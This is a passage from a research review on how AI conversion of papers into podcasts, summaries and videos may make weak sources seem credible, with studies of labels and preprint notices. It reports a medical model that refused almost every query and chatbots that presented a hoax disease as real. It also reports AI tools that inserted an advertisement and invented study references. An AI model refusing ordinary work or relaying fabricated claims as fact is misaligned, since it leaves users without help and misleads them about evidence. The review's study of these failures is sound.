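| Podcast, heard first | +0.64 (p = .04) | −0.44 (p = .13) |
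| Podcast, heard second | +0.17 (p = .40) | −0.51 (p = .02) |
| Search results, seen first | −0.16 (p = .46) | +0.35 (p = .20) |
| Search results, seen second | −0.28 (p = .09) | −0.17 (p = .39) |

People moved in the direction the podcast leaned in all four podcast comparisons, but moved in the direction the search results leaned in only one of four. A slanted podcast may therefore be more persuasive than a slanted page of search results. However, only two of the eight differences are statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for making eight comparisons. Wang and colleagues also did not test the podcasts directly against the search results.

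In an earlier master's thesis, *How do AI-generated Podcasts Influence the Opinions of Users on Debated Topics?*, the same lead author compared the formats directly by assigning 324 people to search results, an AI summary or an AI podcast (Wang, 2025). Attitudes shifted in either direction by an average of 0.82 points with search results, 0.90 with summaries and 0.94 with podcasts. The thesis reports no significant difference between the media (F = 0.646, p = .524).

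That test isn't ideal, because it used the direction of each shift as well as its size. If podcasts had strongly persuaded people both for and against, the shifts would have canceled out. The thesis also reports a better test, of whether the slant of the material mattered more in one medium than in another, and that wasn't significant either (p = .688). The slant had a clear effect, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

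People spent an average of 43 seconds on the search results, 67 seconds on the summary and 602 seconds on the friendly, conversational podcast. The podcast changed opinions hardly more than the summary did, although people spent about nine times as long on it. Some listeners stopped within three minutes, so the podcast might have had more effect on people who chose to listen.

Neither study measured how credible people found the material. Several of the topics, including abortion, are largely questions of values, so people could change their minds without misjudging the evidence. The search pages in the 2026 study had AI overviews, so everyone in that study saw at least some converted material in both media.

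### When style lowers credibility

Conversion can also make research seem less credible. *PaperTok* (2026) showed each of 100 members of the public three short AI-generated videos about the same research paper, made by different tools. One tool was PaperTok, the researchers' own system. The style of another, PDFtoBrainrot (named after slang for mindless online clips), scored lowest on every measure of credibility. The paper was the same, so the difference must have come from the tools.

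The result doesn't isolate the effect of visual style, because the tools also wrote different scripts and credited the source differently. PaperTok ends its videos with a two-second image of the paper's first page and the names of its authors. In an earlier round of interviews, one participant complained that PDFtoBrainrot's video "doesn't even cite the paper." Another thought that obviously artificial pictures made a video seem careless.

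A style can seem credible without being accurate. PaperTok's instructions to its language model include replacing "The findings suggest" with "This means." They also require the opening line to be a question when a statement might exaggerate the research. A PaperTok video can therefore open cautiously, omit a hedge in the middle and end by showing a real paper.

### Higher ratings and lost discernment

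Even a clear rise in average credibility ratings would not show whether conversion had changed the gap between strong and weak sources. Suppose people rate a strong source 5.0 out of 7 and a weak one 3.0 when they read the originals, but 5.4 and 4.6 after conversion. The average has risen by one point, from 4.0 to 5.0, but the gap has shrunk from 2.0 to 0.8.

If both sources had gained one point instead, the average would have risen just as much, but people could correct for the change by raising their threshold one point. Someone who used to rely on anything rated above 4 could now rely only on sources rated above 5.

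Being stricter works less well when the gap between the strong and weak sources has shrunk, because people's ratings vary. Suppose individual ratings of each source have a standard deviation of 1.2. With the originals, a random rating of the strong source would be higher than a random rating of the weak one about 88% of the time, and this wouldn't change if both sources gained a point. With average ratings of 5.4 and 4.6, it would be higher only 68% of the time, and any cutoff would let through more weak sources or reject more strong ones.

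The rating scale can exaggerate this kind of loss. A source that starts at 5.0 can gain at most two points, while one that starts at 3.0 can gain four. Researchers could check for this by also asking people which of two sources they would rather rely on.

The sweetener ratings weakly suggest that readers were less discerning with the relayed versions. Readers trusted the original hedged text 0.37 points more than the original overconfident one, but they trusted the relayed overconfident text 0.06 points more than the relayed hedged one. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test whether this change was statistically significant. It is also hard to say how much more trust the hedged original deserved, because neither original cited real evidence, although the hedged one did acknowledge uncertainty.

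Polished AI writing doesn't make people believe everything. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave each of 99 Polish university students one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health. GPT-4 wrote all three in the same style and at the same length. The accurate dialogue described known effects of exercise on the brain and stress hormones. The moderately pseudoscientific one claimed that exercise "detoxifies the brain," and the extreme one claimed that electromagnetic fields from the muscles realign neural pathways.

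The students rated the accurate dialogue 5.30 out of 7 for credibility, the moderate one 3.73 and the extreme one 3.36. Good style therefore still left the pseudoscientific versions at least 1.5 points below the accurate one. The students did not rate the extreme version, which invented physics, significantly lower than the moderate one, which made a vague claim about detoxing. Their willingness to share the dialogues did not differ significantly either.

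Students who scored higher on intellectual humility (recognizing that one's own views may be wrong) rated the pseudoscientific dialogues lower than other students did, but rated the accurate one about the same. Some people may therefore remain better than others at telling accurate content from pseudoscience when everything they read is fluent.

However, the students could detect the weak dialogues from their claims, such as the one about magnetic muscles. This wouldn't work for the magnesium preprint, because "magnesium improves sleep" sounds the same whether the trial had 30 volunteers or 3,000. To tell those trials apart, a listener needs facts about the source that conversion may leave out. Rządeczka and colleagues also tested only AI dialogues, so the gap might have been larger or smaller if students had read a journal article and a crank's website.

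### The experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test would vary both the quality of the source and its format. In the simplest design, one group would read a strong paper, another would read a weak one, and two more would hear AI podcasts made from those papers. The main result would be the weak source's gain in credibility ratings from conversion minus the strong source's gain. In the invented example, the weak source gains 1.6 points and the strong one gains 0.4, so the difference is 1.2, the same amount by which discernment fell.

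The two papers should make similar claims, such as a large published trial and a small preprint that both report better sleep with magnesium. Otherwise, people's ratings might reflect which claim they prefer. The experiment would also need many pairs of papers and several podcasts from each paper. The sweetener study relied on a single script, which may have been unusually convincing or unconvincing.

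More versions of each paper would help explain any change:

| Version | What it would help measure |
|---|---|
| The original, with its journal name or preprint notice | The starting point |
| The original with those details removed | The effect of losing information about status |
| The podcast script, as text | The effect of the new wording |
| The podcast itself | The effect of voices and production |
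| A clear summary by an expert who states the source's status | How confident a well-informed reader would be |

The expert's summary supplies the well-informed baseline needed to separate laundering from better understanding.

Researchers should tell every group that gets an AI version the same thing about who made it, since this can affect how people listen. In *Voices of Authority?!* (2026), for example, people who knew that AI had made a podcast felt less need to check its facts. Researchers should also ask separately about the hosts, the claim and the paper behind it.

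In its simplest design, the study would need about 2,000 people, 500 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point fall in discernment. This again assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, and that each person rates one source. The study could use fewer people if each rated several sources, but people who both heard podcasts and read papers might notice the difference in polish more than they would in ordinary life.

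Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies both the quality of the source and the format. Rządeczka and colleagues varied the quality of the content but kept the format the same. *PaperTok* varied the style of video but used the same paper for each viewer. The sunscreen podcast study compared audio with text, but only for a false message. The results can't simply be combined, because the studies used different topics, questions and participants.

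Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 1,000 readers across their five studies, half as many as the simplest version of this experiment would need.

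## Cases on real platforms

No one has run that experiment yet, and the other evidence comes from cases in which an AI tool or a video channel handled a source badly. In many of these cases, someone compared the output with the original and found what was missing or what the tool had made up. We can learn much less from them about the effect on audiences, because hardly anyone asked the people who read, heard or watched the result what they believed.

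### Two preprints about an invented disease

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They wanted to see whether chatbots would filter out false information. They described the condition in two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

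The team made the joke easy to spot. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser," and the listed university and its city do not exist. The team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and listed the Sideshow Bob Foundation among the funders. They also stated in the methods section that the whole paper was made up, including its 50 participants, as Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

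In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition," and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Smithsonian magazine took these answers from Chris Stokel-Walker's report in *Nature*. Some were replies to questions that named bixonimania, which implies that the disease exists. Others were replies to questions about discolored eyelids and blue light.

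When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled out other conditions and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen. Many people with sore eyes would have stopped asking before then.

The preprints were about as weak as a source can be, and the chatbots' answers omitted both the preprints' status and the admission in them that they were fake. In that respect, bixonimania fits credibility laundering better than any other case in this section. But nobody tested whether people found the answers more believable than the preprints. Some answers may also have come from the Medium posts instead of the preprints, in which case the chatbots hadn't removed the preprints' warnings.

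Other researchers were the people most clearly misled. Three authors at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India cited the preprints as genuine in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal published by Springer Nature. *Bixonimania* (2026), a post on the political commentary blog Legal Insurrection, reports that the journal later retracted their article.

It isn't clear that AI contributed to this mistake. Osmanovic Thunström connects it with researchers' growing reliance on AI tools to find references, but an author who copied the reference from an ordinary search page without opening the paper would have made the same error. The journal's reviewers missed it too. Osmanovic Thunström also thinks the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she didn't describe comparing the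 chatbots' answers before and after the article appeared.

The preprint server has since removed both papers. News outlets now report that bixonimania is a hoax, so a chatbot that searches the web should be able to find the correction. Most weak preprints never get that much coverage.

### Why clinical wording may help a false claim

Osmanovic Thunström attached a university and a named researcher to her invented disease because she expected AI systems to treat these as marks of a good source. In a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested whether the form of a medical text affects how language models respond to false claims in it.

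According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researchers gave the models real hospital discharge notes with a single false recommendation added, such as telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. They also gave them common health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios written by doctors.

Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with neutral wording, the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit posts. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* gives a figure of roughly 32% across all the material.

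The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% probably exaggerates the effect of clinical wording, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. Popular myths on Reddit have often been debunked elsewhere on the web, so a model could have learned the corrections during training, but no corrections existed for recommendations the researchers had just invented. The false sentence in a discharge note also appeared among many true ones.

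The researchers ran a better test by rewording the same claims. The models accepted a claim more often when the researchers added that a senior clinician with extensive experience had confirmed it. Adding that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, so persuasive wording did not always make the models more likely to accept it.

Results also varied widely by model. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, and Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model from Google, accepted more than 60%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. All of these models are now old. Mount Sinai's press release gives the study's size as nine models and more than a million prompts, whereas a comment in the journal, reprinted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and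 3.4 million prompts.

According to the same comment, the researchers didn't study users' trust, so the results can't show credibility laundering. But they do suggest how it could start. If a conversion tool responds to authoritative wording the same way, it is less likely to add a caveat to a weak source that reads like a hospital note or a journal article than to one that reads like a forum post.

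Reporting a claim is also different from accepting it. A faithful summary of the discharge note should include its recommendation of cold milk, but the tool could then present cold milk as good advice. Omar suggests that before adopting a system, hospitals and developers use the study's dataset to measure how often it passes on false claims.

### How preprint services present their AI versions

Some preprint servers now arrange AI conversion themselves, so they have a chance to pass on the warning that medRxiv asks journalists to give. bioRxiv, the equivalent server for biology, began with audio versions of its neuroscience abstracts, made by a service called PaperPlayer and announced in April 2023 (bioRxiv, 2023). Audio that reads out only the abstract should keep the authors' hedges, but it would omit any preprint notice elsewhere on the web page.

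That November, bioRxiv began a pilot that gave every new preprint three AI summaries. According to the launch post quoted in LaLIST's *Broadening audience, increasing understanding* (2023), one was for people with little scientific training, one for scientists in other fields and one for experts. The software worked from the full text, so it didn't rely on an abstract that may overstate the findings.

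ScienceCast (2023), the company that supplied the summaries, also promised audio versions on its own website. Its announcement refers to "scientific papers" and "scientific studies" but never uses the word "preprint," which bioRxiv's post used in the sentence that introduced the summaries. The recordings themselves might make the distinction clearer. But someone who listens on ScienceCast's site has left bioRxiv, where the paper's status is easiest to see.

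arXiv, a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, began a similar pilot in April 2025. ScienceCast's software automatically made a 60-second audio summary soon after each new paper in high-energy astrophysics appeared, according to arXiv's announcement, which the librarian Gary Price (2025) quoted on the library news site infoDOCKET. arXiv later added audio from alphaXiv, a separate company whose website helps people read and discuss arXiv papers.

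arXiv gives each paper a page for its audio. The one for *From mass-loss histories to lightcurves* (2026), an astrophysics preprint, describes ScienceCast's recording as an "AI-generated audio summary." The one for *Interactive Visual Exploration of Topic Models using Graphs* (2014), a computer science paper, offers an "AI-generated lecture" from alphaXiv that is "designed to be concise, informative, and neutral." Both pages therefore have an AI label, but neither mentions peer review. Listeners have to click through to the other company's site, where the recording itself may or may not mention it.

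This probably does little harm in astrophysics, because people who browse arXiv for new papers on exploding stars generally know that nobody has reviewed them yet. alphaXiv has a broader audience, with millions of users in universities and industry, according to the Brown Institute, which gave the company its first grant (*Magic Grant ‘alphaXiv’ Raises $7M Seed Round*). alphaXiv also turns papers into blog-style summaries. It's hard to say whether these make a paper seem more or less credible, since a blog post is easier to read than a paper but looks less authoritative.

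A recording made when a paper first appears can also go out of date. If it correctly calls the paper unreviewed, it will be wrong once a journal has reviewed and published the paper.

Other organizations have made different choices:

- Yale School of Medicine publishes AI summaries of its researchers' work but tells staff not to generate them for preprints. One of the paper's authors checks each summary before it goes online. This keeps unreviewed papers out, so readers don't need a separate warning about them.
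- The notes for one research podcast on Audible explain that AI generated the summary, that a contributing author reviewed it, and that the views in it are "not official peer-reviewed content." The June 2025 episode on electrodes made from food starch links to an article in an American Chemical Society journal, which is peer-reviewed. The notice is about the podcast, but a listener could easily conclude that nobody had reviewed the article.
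- A soil physics laboratory gives each of its NotebookLM podcasts a star rating for how accurately it represents the paper, according to UC Merced's *PaperCast*. This is a rating of faithfulness, not of the paper's quality.

None of these cases includes evidence that a listener mistook a preprint for a reviewed paper. They show only that a service can carefully disclose its use of AI without saying whether the source has been peer reviewed.

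### Academia.edu and its synthetic chief executive

Academia.edu, a commercial site where researchers share their work, has made podcasts from papers without a request from the authors. In the summer of 2025 it emailed one to Bonnie Shucha, director of the law library at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The five-minute podcast condensed her 41-page article on how law professors can get accurate citation counts and make their work more visible, according to UW–Madison Libraries' *‘Chronicle of Higher Ed’ recounts Law Library director’s challenges* (2026).

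Shucha reviewed the podcast in *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts of Scholarly Works*, a post on the law library's blog, WisBlawg. The podcast identified its host as Richard Price, Academia.edu's chief executive, and the audio included no notice that AI had made it. That notice was in the email to Shucha, who had written the article and was well placed to notice mistakes, so it did not reach the podcast's audience.

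Using Richard Price's name matters because, unlike NotebookLM's anonymous hosts, he has a reputation as the head of a company that many academics know. Listeners could reasonably have thought he had read the article and found it worth discussing.

The podcast also missed most of the article's main themes and added an advertisement. Where Shucha had recommended sharing work on social media, the host gave the example of posting drafts "on platforms like, oh, you know, Academia.edu—a little plug there," which wasn't in the article. Shucha hadn't asked for anything, whereas the Tow Center had to instruct NotebookLM to get its slanted podcasts.

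This doesn't fit the definition of credibility laundering, because Shucha's article wasn't a weak source. Instead, an advertisement the software had added gained credibility from a scholarly article, though how much it gained is debatable. Shucha felt the podcast had put words in her mouth, but "a little plug there" also sounds like a host's own aside, and few listeners would be surprised to hear a chief executive promote his company.

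Anaise Irvine, who edits a research blog at Auckland University of Technology, describes getting a stranger result in Thesislink's *AI Can Turn Research Papers into Podcasts*. Academia.edu's AI version of Richard Price called a 90,000-word PhD thesis on genetic engineering in fiction "fascinating," then got its title wrong, changing "Dehumanisation" to "Humanisation." It also changed CRISPR, a method of editing genes, to "CRPR" and left words out of many sentences, including "Technology won; just bring privilege."

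Listeners would be more likely to underrate the thesis than to overrate it. Irvine worried that they might think the author had misunderstood basic terms. So not every tool adds polish when it converts a source.

NotebookLM did much better with both authors' work. Shucha thought its podcast captured all the major themes of her article. Irvine found the 23-minute version of the thesis surprisingly accurate, with one significant flaw. The thesis was about fictional clones, but the hosts kept applying it to the listener's own body, and the podcast's title was "Who Owns Your Patented Body." An exaggeration was therefore more likely to go unnoticed in the better-sounding podcast.

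Other scholars complained to the Chronicle of Higher Education about Academia.edu's podcasts, and Richard Price told the newspaper that his engineers were working on improvements. By then the site had started making comics. Shucha wrote in WisBlawg (2026) that it sent her one about her article on the origins of Wisconsin's anti-sex-trafficking law, with misspellings, repeated text and cut-off captions. She could decide whether it appeared on her profile but couldn't correct it, though the company was working on letting authors make revisions.

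Shucha wants authors to be able to approve and revise anything made from their work. This would have removed the invented advertisement. It would help less with weak sources, because someone who wrote a poor paper has little reason to tone down a flattering podcast.

### Videos with invented doctors and invented studies

The largest audience figures come from YouTube, where many channels have no weak source to launder because they make up the evidence themselves.

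The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Deceitful AI Videos Mislead Seniors on Important Health Issues* looked at channels that give health advice to older people. One of them, Senior Secrets, had 321,000 subscribers. Its most popular video, with 3.3 million views in two months, told people to do five other exercises instead of walking. It relied on a "groundbreaking" 2024 study from Copenhagen. The video's description cited a real journal, volume and issue, but the study wasn't in that issue or anywhere else.

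The office then checked all 65 scientific references listed with the most popular videos on four such channels and could find only five of them. The channels weren't a random sample, so the proportion may be different elsewhere. The fake references usually had a real journal and issue, so a viewer would have had to look them up to notice they were fake.

*YouTube's fake doctors*, an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es, counted 1,046 health channels that used AI, almost all fronted by synthetic doctors. These doctors wore medical uniforms, carried stethoscopes and sat in imitation offices, and some claimed decades of experience. The channels had published more than 96,400 videos in 33 languages. More than three quarters of the channels had appeared since the start of 2025.

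In 2023, BBC journalists found more than 50 channels in over 20 languages that presented false claims as science, according to BBC Newsround's *AI used to target kids with disinformation*. Their subjects included aliens and pyramids that produced electricity. The journalists set up children's accounts on YouTube and watched genuine science videos for four days, after which YouTube also recommended the false ones. The creators had tagged their videos as "educational content," a sign of credibility that uploaders choose for themselves.

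The examples in the table involve quite different faults.

| Claim | What was behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Older people should do five exercises instead of walking | A Copenhagen study that doesn't exist | Fabrication |
| Flaxseed lowers blood pressure as well as medication does | An apparently invented Toronto study. Real trials suggest that flaxseed may help, but didn't compare it with medication | Fabrication, and exaggeration of real evidence |
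| The pyramids of Giza produced electricity | Probably material from genuine science videos, altered with AI | Distortion of better sources |
| "100 per cent of cancer" can disappear within 24 hours | The channel's own video about daily habits that may help prevent cancer | Exaggeration in the thumbnail image |

None of these is a clear case of credibility laundering. A video about electric pyramids would be one if its makers had fed an existing fringe book into an AI tool and viewers had found the theory more believable than the book's readers did. The cancer thumbnail comes closest because it turned weak material into something stronger, but the resulting claim was so extreme that it may have been less believable.

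The distinction affects which remedies could work. A tool that labeled each source as a preprint, an opinion piece or a retracted paper would have no accurate label for the Copenhagen study. Checking whether the reference exists would catch that study immediately, but it wouldn't help with the magnesium preprint, which is easy to find.

YouTube told the BBC that it recommends YouTube Kids, which has stricter standards, for children under 13. It also said that it shows information panels with context from other organizations on videos about conspiracy theories, but the BBC found panels on only a few of the videos from the 50 channels. YouTube, which normally keeps about 40% of the advertising money, didn't answer questions about its income from the channels.

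YouTube's later policy against "mass-produced and repetitious content" still allows AI videos that are neither, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society. Some of the channels on Maldita's list had disappeared by July 31, 2026, and YouTube had put an AI label on some of the remaining videos. Similar videos on Facebook from one of the synthetic doctors, "Dr" Camille Reyes, had no AI label.

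The people behind the channels have said little. One company told the BBC that its videos were for entertainment and that it didn't use AI for most of its scripts. McGill's writer contacted five channels, and one replied, asking in Vietnamese what they could help each other develop.

### What view counts and complaints leave out

The channels on Maldita's list had almost 1.84 billion views in total, an average of about 19,000 per video, though a few popular videos probably account for much of the total. The figure includes every video on the channels, and Maldita doesn't report checking the claims in all of them. Some accounts are much older than current AI tools (one dates from 2006), so some of the views may come from videos made without AI.

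Even an exact count of views of false AI videos wouldn't show how many people believed them. The same person may watch twice, leave after a few seconds or watch because the claim is ridiculous. Others may have believed the claim before watching. Subscriber counts don't show this either, because one person can subscribe to dozens of these channels.

Sales would be stronger evidence, since people seldom pay for advice they think is worthless. Some of the channels sell health guides, including one in French for about 8 euros, and a channel with 1.6 million subscribers offers memberships for up to 24.99 euros a month. Maldita.es reports the prices but not how many people paid.

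Evidence of what viewers thought is limited. On a channel presented by a synthetic French urologist, one viewer asked in the comments why his voice had been dubbed into English if he worked in France. The viewer had noticed something was wrong but apparently still thought the doctor was real.

The BBC also showed two of the false videos to two groups of children aged 10 to 12, one in Britain and one in Thailand. One girl said she hadn't been sure that aliens existed, "but now I think they do." Another child was impressed that people so long ago could make electricity. Some noticed the use of AI, and one thought it was funny that the makers hadn't used a human voice. When the journalists explained that the videos were false, one boy said he was confused because he had thought it was real.

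Unlike the view counts, the children's reactions are direct evidence that some of them believed what they saw. But no comparison group read the same claims in a book or heard them from a human presenter, so we can't tell how much the AI production contributed. Children of that age might have believed in electric pyramids in any format, especially when adults had chosen the video for them.

These cases are also a skewed sample because of how they came to light. Shucha and Irvine could spot the errors because they had written the originals, and fact-checkers look for extreme claims, such as a cure for cancer within a day. Neither kind of check would catch a podcast that made an ordinary weak paper seem more credible. The paper's author would probably be pleased with the podcast, and a listener who took the paper for settled science wouldn't know anything was wrong.

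## Do labels and warnings correct the effect?

Two kinds of notice might correct a listener who mistakes a weak paper for settled science. An AI label identifies who or what made the podcast. A status signal, such as "no outside expert has reviewed this paper," describes the source. Experiments suggest that AI labels usually make people a little more suspicious of accurate and inaccurate content alike. Status signals can help people separate strong sources from weak ones, but the improvement is small and depends on whether people notice and understand the signal.

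These experiments test the fourth premise of the argument for credibility laundering, that audiences don't correct for the effects of conversion. Some people can't, because they don't know it has happened, like the authors in Moons's study who hadn't realized that AI had made the podcasts. The experiments test what people do once they're told. Almost all the evidence comes from text, so it may not apply to audio.

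### AI labels and accurate content

The best sample comes from a British study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). In mid-2024, the researchers showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment with no conditions attached, formatted to look like a BBC News page. For about half of the readers, the article ended with a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it.

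The British penalty is small, equivalent to about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. An earlier example supposed that listeners take a full point off anything they know an AI made. The smaller penalty would cancel only part of the full point that the magnesium preprint gained from conversion.

The experiment had no false article, so it couldn't measure discernment directly. But some readers saw an article that mentioned only the benefits of a basic income, while others saw one that also covered drawbacks such as inflation. If the label had made people read more critically, it should have lowered ratings of the one-sided article more. It lowered ratings of both by about the same amount. People seem to have reacted to the label rather than to weaknesses in the article, although a one-sided article can still be accurate.

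The penalty may also have shrunk since 2024, when only 7% of the British public used ChatGPT every week. Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI. The label lowered their ratings by only about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 for everyone else. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI writing seem more normal.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested labels on true and false headlines in two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. People assumed the label meant that an AI had done all the writing without supervision. Such a label is therefore of little use to someone trying to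 tell a good podcast from a bad one.

In an experiment in China, labeling posts as AI-generated made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible. In spring 2024, 433 people each rated eight posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Four were accurate and four spread health rumors, such as false claims about foods that cause cancer. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI." The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points out of 5. The published coefficients imply that it raised the credibility of the false posts by roughly 0.7 points, which would mean it reduced discernment, the gap in credibility between accurate and false posts, by about 0.9 points.

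The researchers suggest that Chinese audiences see AI as objective but cold, which would make factual-sounding claims more convincing and explanations less so. They didn't test this. They had chosen false posts that people in a trial run found fairly unconvincing, so those ratings had more room to rise than to fall. This might explain why the notice didn't lower them, but not why it raised them. The study used only four false posts, and other experiments suggest the opposite, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

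### One podcast experiment and a confusing scale

*Voices of Authority?!* is the only one of these AI label experiments to use a podcast. In it, 60 people listened to five and a half minutes of NotebookLM's hosts discussing AI-generated videos in higher education. Andreas Hebbel-Seeger told one group that AI had made the podcast and left the other to assume that people had. According to the article, listeners who knew about the AI felt less need to check the facts. They also tended to rate the hosts as more trustworthy and expert, and to be more confident in the content, but these three differences weren't statistically significant.

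If so, an AI label on a podcast could backfire by making listeners less careful. But only one of the four tests was significant (p = .038), and that result wouldn't survive a standard correction for multiple tests. Student assistants also recruited the listeners from people they knew, so most were young, well educated and very familiar with AI.

The direction of the result is also unclear. In a note under the results table, 1 means "fully agree" and 5 means "fully disagree." Listeners who knew about the AI averaged 2.00 on the need to check facts, and the others averaged 2.57. If the note is right, the listeners who knew felt more need to check, trusted the hosts less and had less confidence in the content. All four results would then agree with most other research on AI labels. But the note may be a mistake, since the article consistently treats higher numbers as stronger agreement. Until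 someone confirms which way the scale ran, we can't tell from the experiment whether an AI label makes podcast listeners more or less careful.

*Voices of Authority?!* cites a meta-analysis of 13 studies by Schilke and Reimann, which found that disclosing the use of AI consistently reduces trust. A second meta-analysis, of experiments with news, found that people considered articles labeled as AI-generated less credible. However, in a 2026 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, AI labels changed who people thought had written a message but didn't make the message less persuasive. The British readers likewise rated the article less accurate without changing their minds about the policy.

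AI labels are a poor way to keep weak sources from seeming more credible, because podcasts about the 3,000-person trial and the magnesium preprint would carry the same label. The warnings about AI in the sunscreen study have the same limitation.

### Telling readers that a study is a preprint

A status signal at least differs between the two papers. In *Caution, Preprint!*, Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) tested whether people without scientific training use it. In four of their five experiments, participants rated the same five findings, such as that poverty drains people's attention. Some participants were told that the findings came from peer-reviewed articles, and others that they came from preprints. All five had actually appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. The difference between the two groups' ratings therefore directly measures how much people use peer review to tell sources apart.

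| Experiment | People | What the preprint group learned | Peer-reviewed, out of 7 | Preprint, out of 7 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Germany | 204 | The findings were preprints | 4.24 | 4.09 | 0.18, not significant |
| Study 2, United States | 466 | The findings were preprints | 4.73 | 4.58 | 0.14, not significant |
| Study 4, Germany | 113 | A long explanation of peer review and preprints | 4.15 | 3.67 | 0.70 |
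| Study 5, United States | 727 in all | Preprints are not peer reviewed | 4.65 | 4.42 | 0.21 |
| Study 5 | | A short explanation from the authors | 4.65 | 4.39 | 0.25 |
| Study 5 | | A short explanation from no named source | 4.65 | 4.31 | 0.33 |

In the remaining experiment, 52 people read the long explanation and then rated preprints and peer-reviewed research in general. The gap was much larger, at 1.63 points, probably because they compared the two side by side. Podcast listeners, however, usually hear about one paper at a time.

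Wingen and colleagues conclude that people need a brief explanation. Their short version said in three sentences that independent researchers normally judge a paper's quality before publication, and that nobody had yet done so for this one. But the table doesn't show that the explanation was necessary. The word "preprint" alone produced a gap of 0.15 points in both countries, and adding that preprints aren't peer reviewed produced a gap that wasn't much larger, at 0.23. The three notices in Study 5 also didn't differ significantly in their effect on credibility. The explanations did make people less likely to think that the findings had gone through strict quality control, so they probably improved understanding more than they changed credibility ratings.

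These participants were also unusually attentive. In the two American experiments, the researchers asked how the findings had been published and excluded anyone who answered wrongly twice. This removed more than a third of the people in Study 2 and almost 30% in Study 5. People listening to a podcast while cooking may pay less attention than those who remained.

### Noticing a preprint notice without understanding it

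Notices had less effect in news articles, which are closer to what people ordinarily encounter. Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2023), in *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain*, gave 415 American adults a news report about whether side effects are a sign that a COVID-19 vaccine is working. Some versions called the study a preprint and briefly explained the term. The label and explanation had no detectable effect on how certain the science seemed to readers, how much they trusted the scientists or the reporting, or whether they planned to get vaccinated. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.28 or more, so it could have missed effects as small as some of those in the table.

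Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025), in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, tested a fuller notice, which added that the study had not yet appeared in a scientific journal. The participants were 431 members of the American public and 837 college students, and the article was about mixing brands of booster vaccine. Both groups noticed the added text, but only the students rated the science as more uncertain with it (4.06 out of 7, compared with 3.67 without). Among the general public, the notice made no significant difference (3.51 with it and 3.59 without).

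Among the public, people who agreed more strongly that the article had disclosed the study's status also thought the science was slightly more certain. This is only a correlation, but some readers may have taken the disclosure as a sign of careful reporting. A podcast host who mentions that a paper is a preprint and then discusses it enthusiastically might seem more credible for the same reason.

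The students thought the science was less certain but trusted the scientists and the article as much as before. An ideal status signal would produce this more useful response, because posting a preprint isn't dishonest. A study that measures only trust in the scientists could therefore miss that a signal is working.

This is partly because few people know what a preprint is. Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024), in *Public understanding of preprints*, analyzed about 1,700 definitions of the term, including those written by participants in the booster experiments. About 28% of the students defined it accurately, for example as a paper that hadn't been peer reviewed, compared with 10% of the general public. Reading a definition in the news article helped the students but not the public. One person thought "preprint" meant the text was easier to understand. In the earlier vaccine study,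 another thought it was a news story that hadn't yet reached all the mainstream media. Some took it to mean "complete and credible" information that would soon appear on paper, according to Absolutely Maybe, a PLOS blog.

Two of the researchers, Chelsea Ratcliff and Alice Fleerackers, advise journalists to explain peer review briefly and to warn readers that a preprint's findings could change (University of Georgia's *What is a preprint?*). The advice seems sensible, but its support comes mainly from Wingen's experiments, where the notice was hard to miss and the researchers checked that people had understood it. In a news article, the notice was one sentence among many. A podcast is probably more like the news article, and listeners can't glance back at a sentence they missed. But a speaker can also make a warning harder to skip than a banner is. None of the preprint experiments used audio,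 so it isn't clear which matters more.

### Hedges and ratings of evidence

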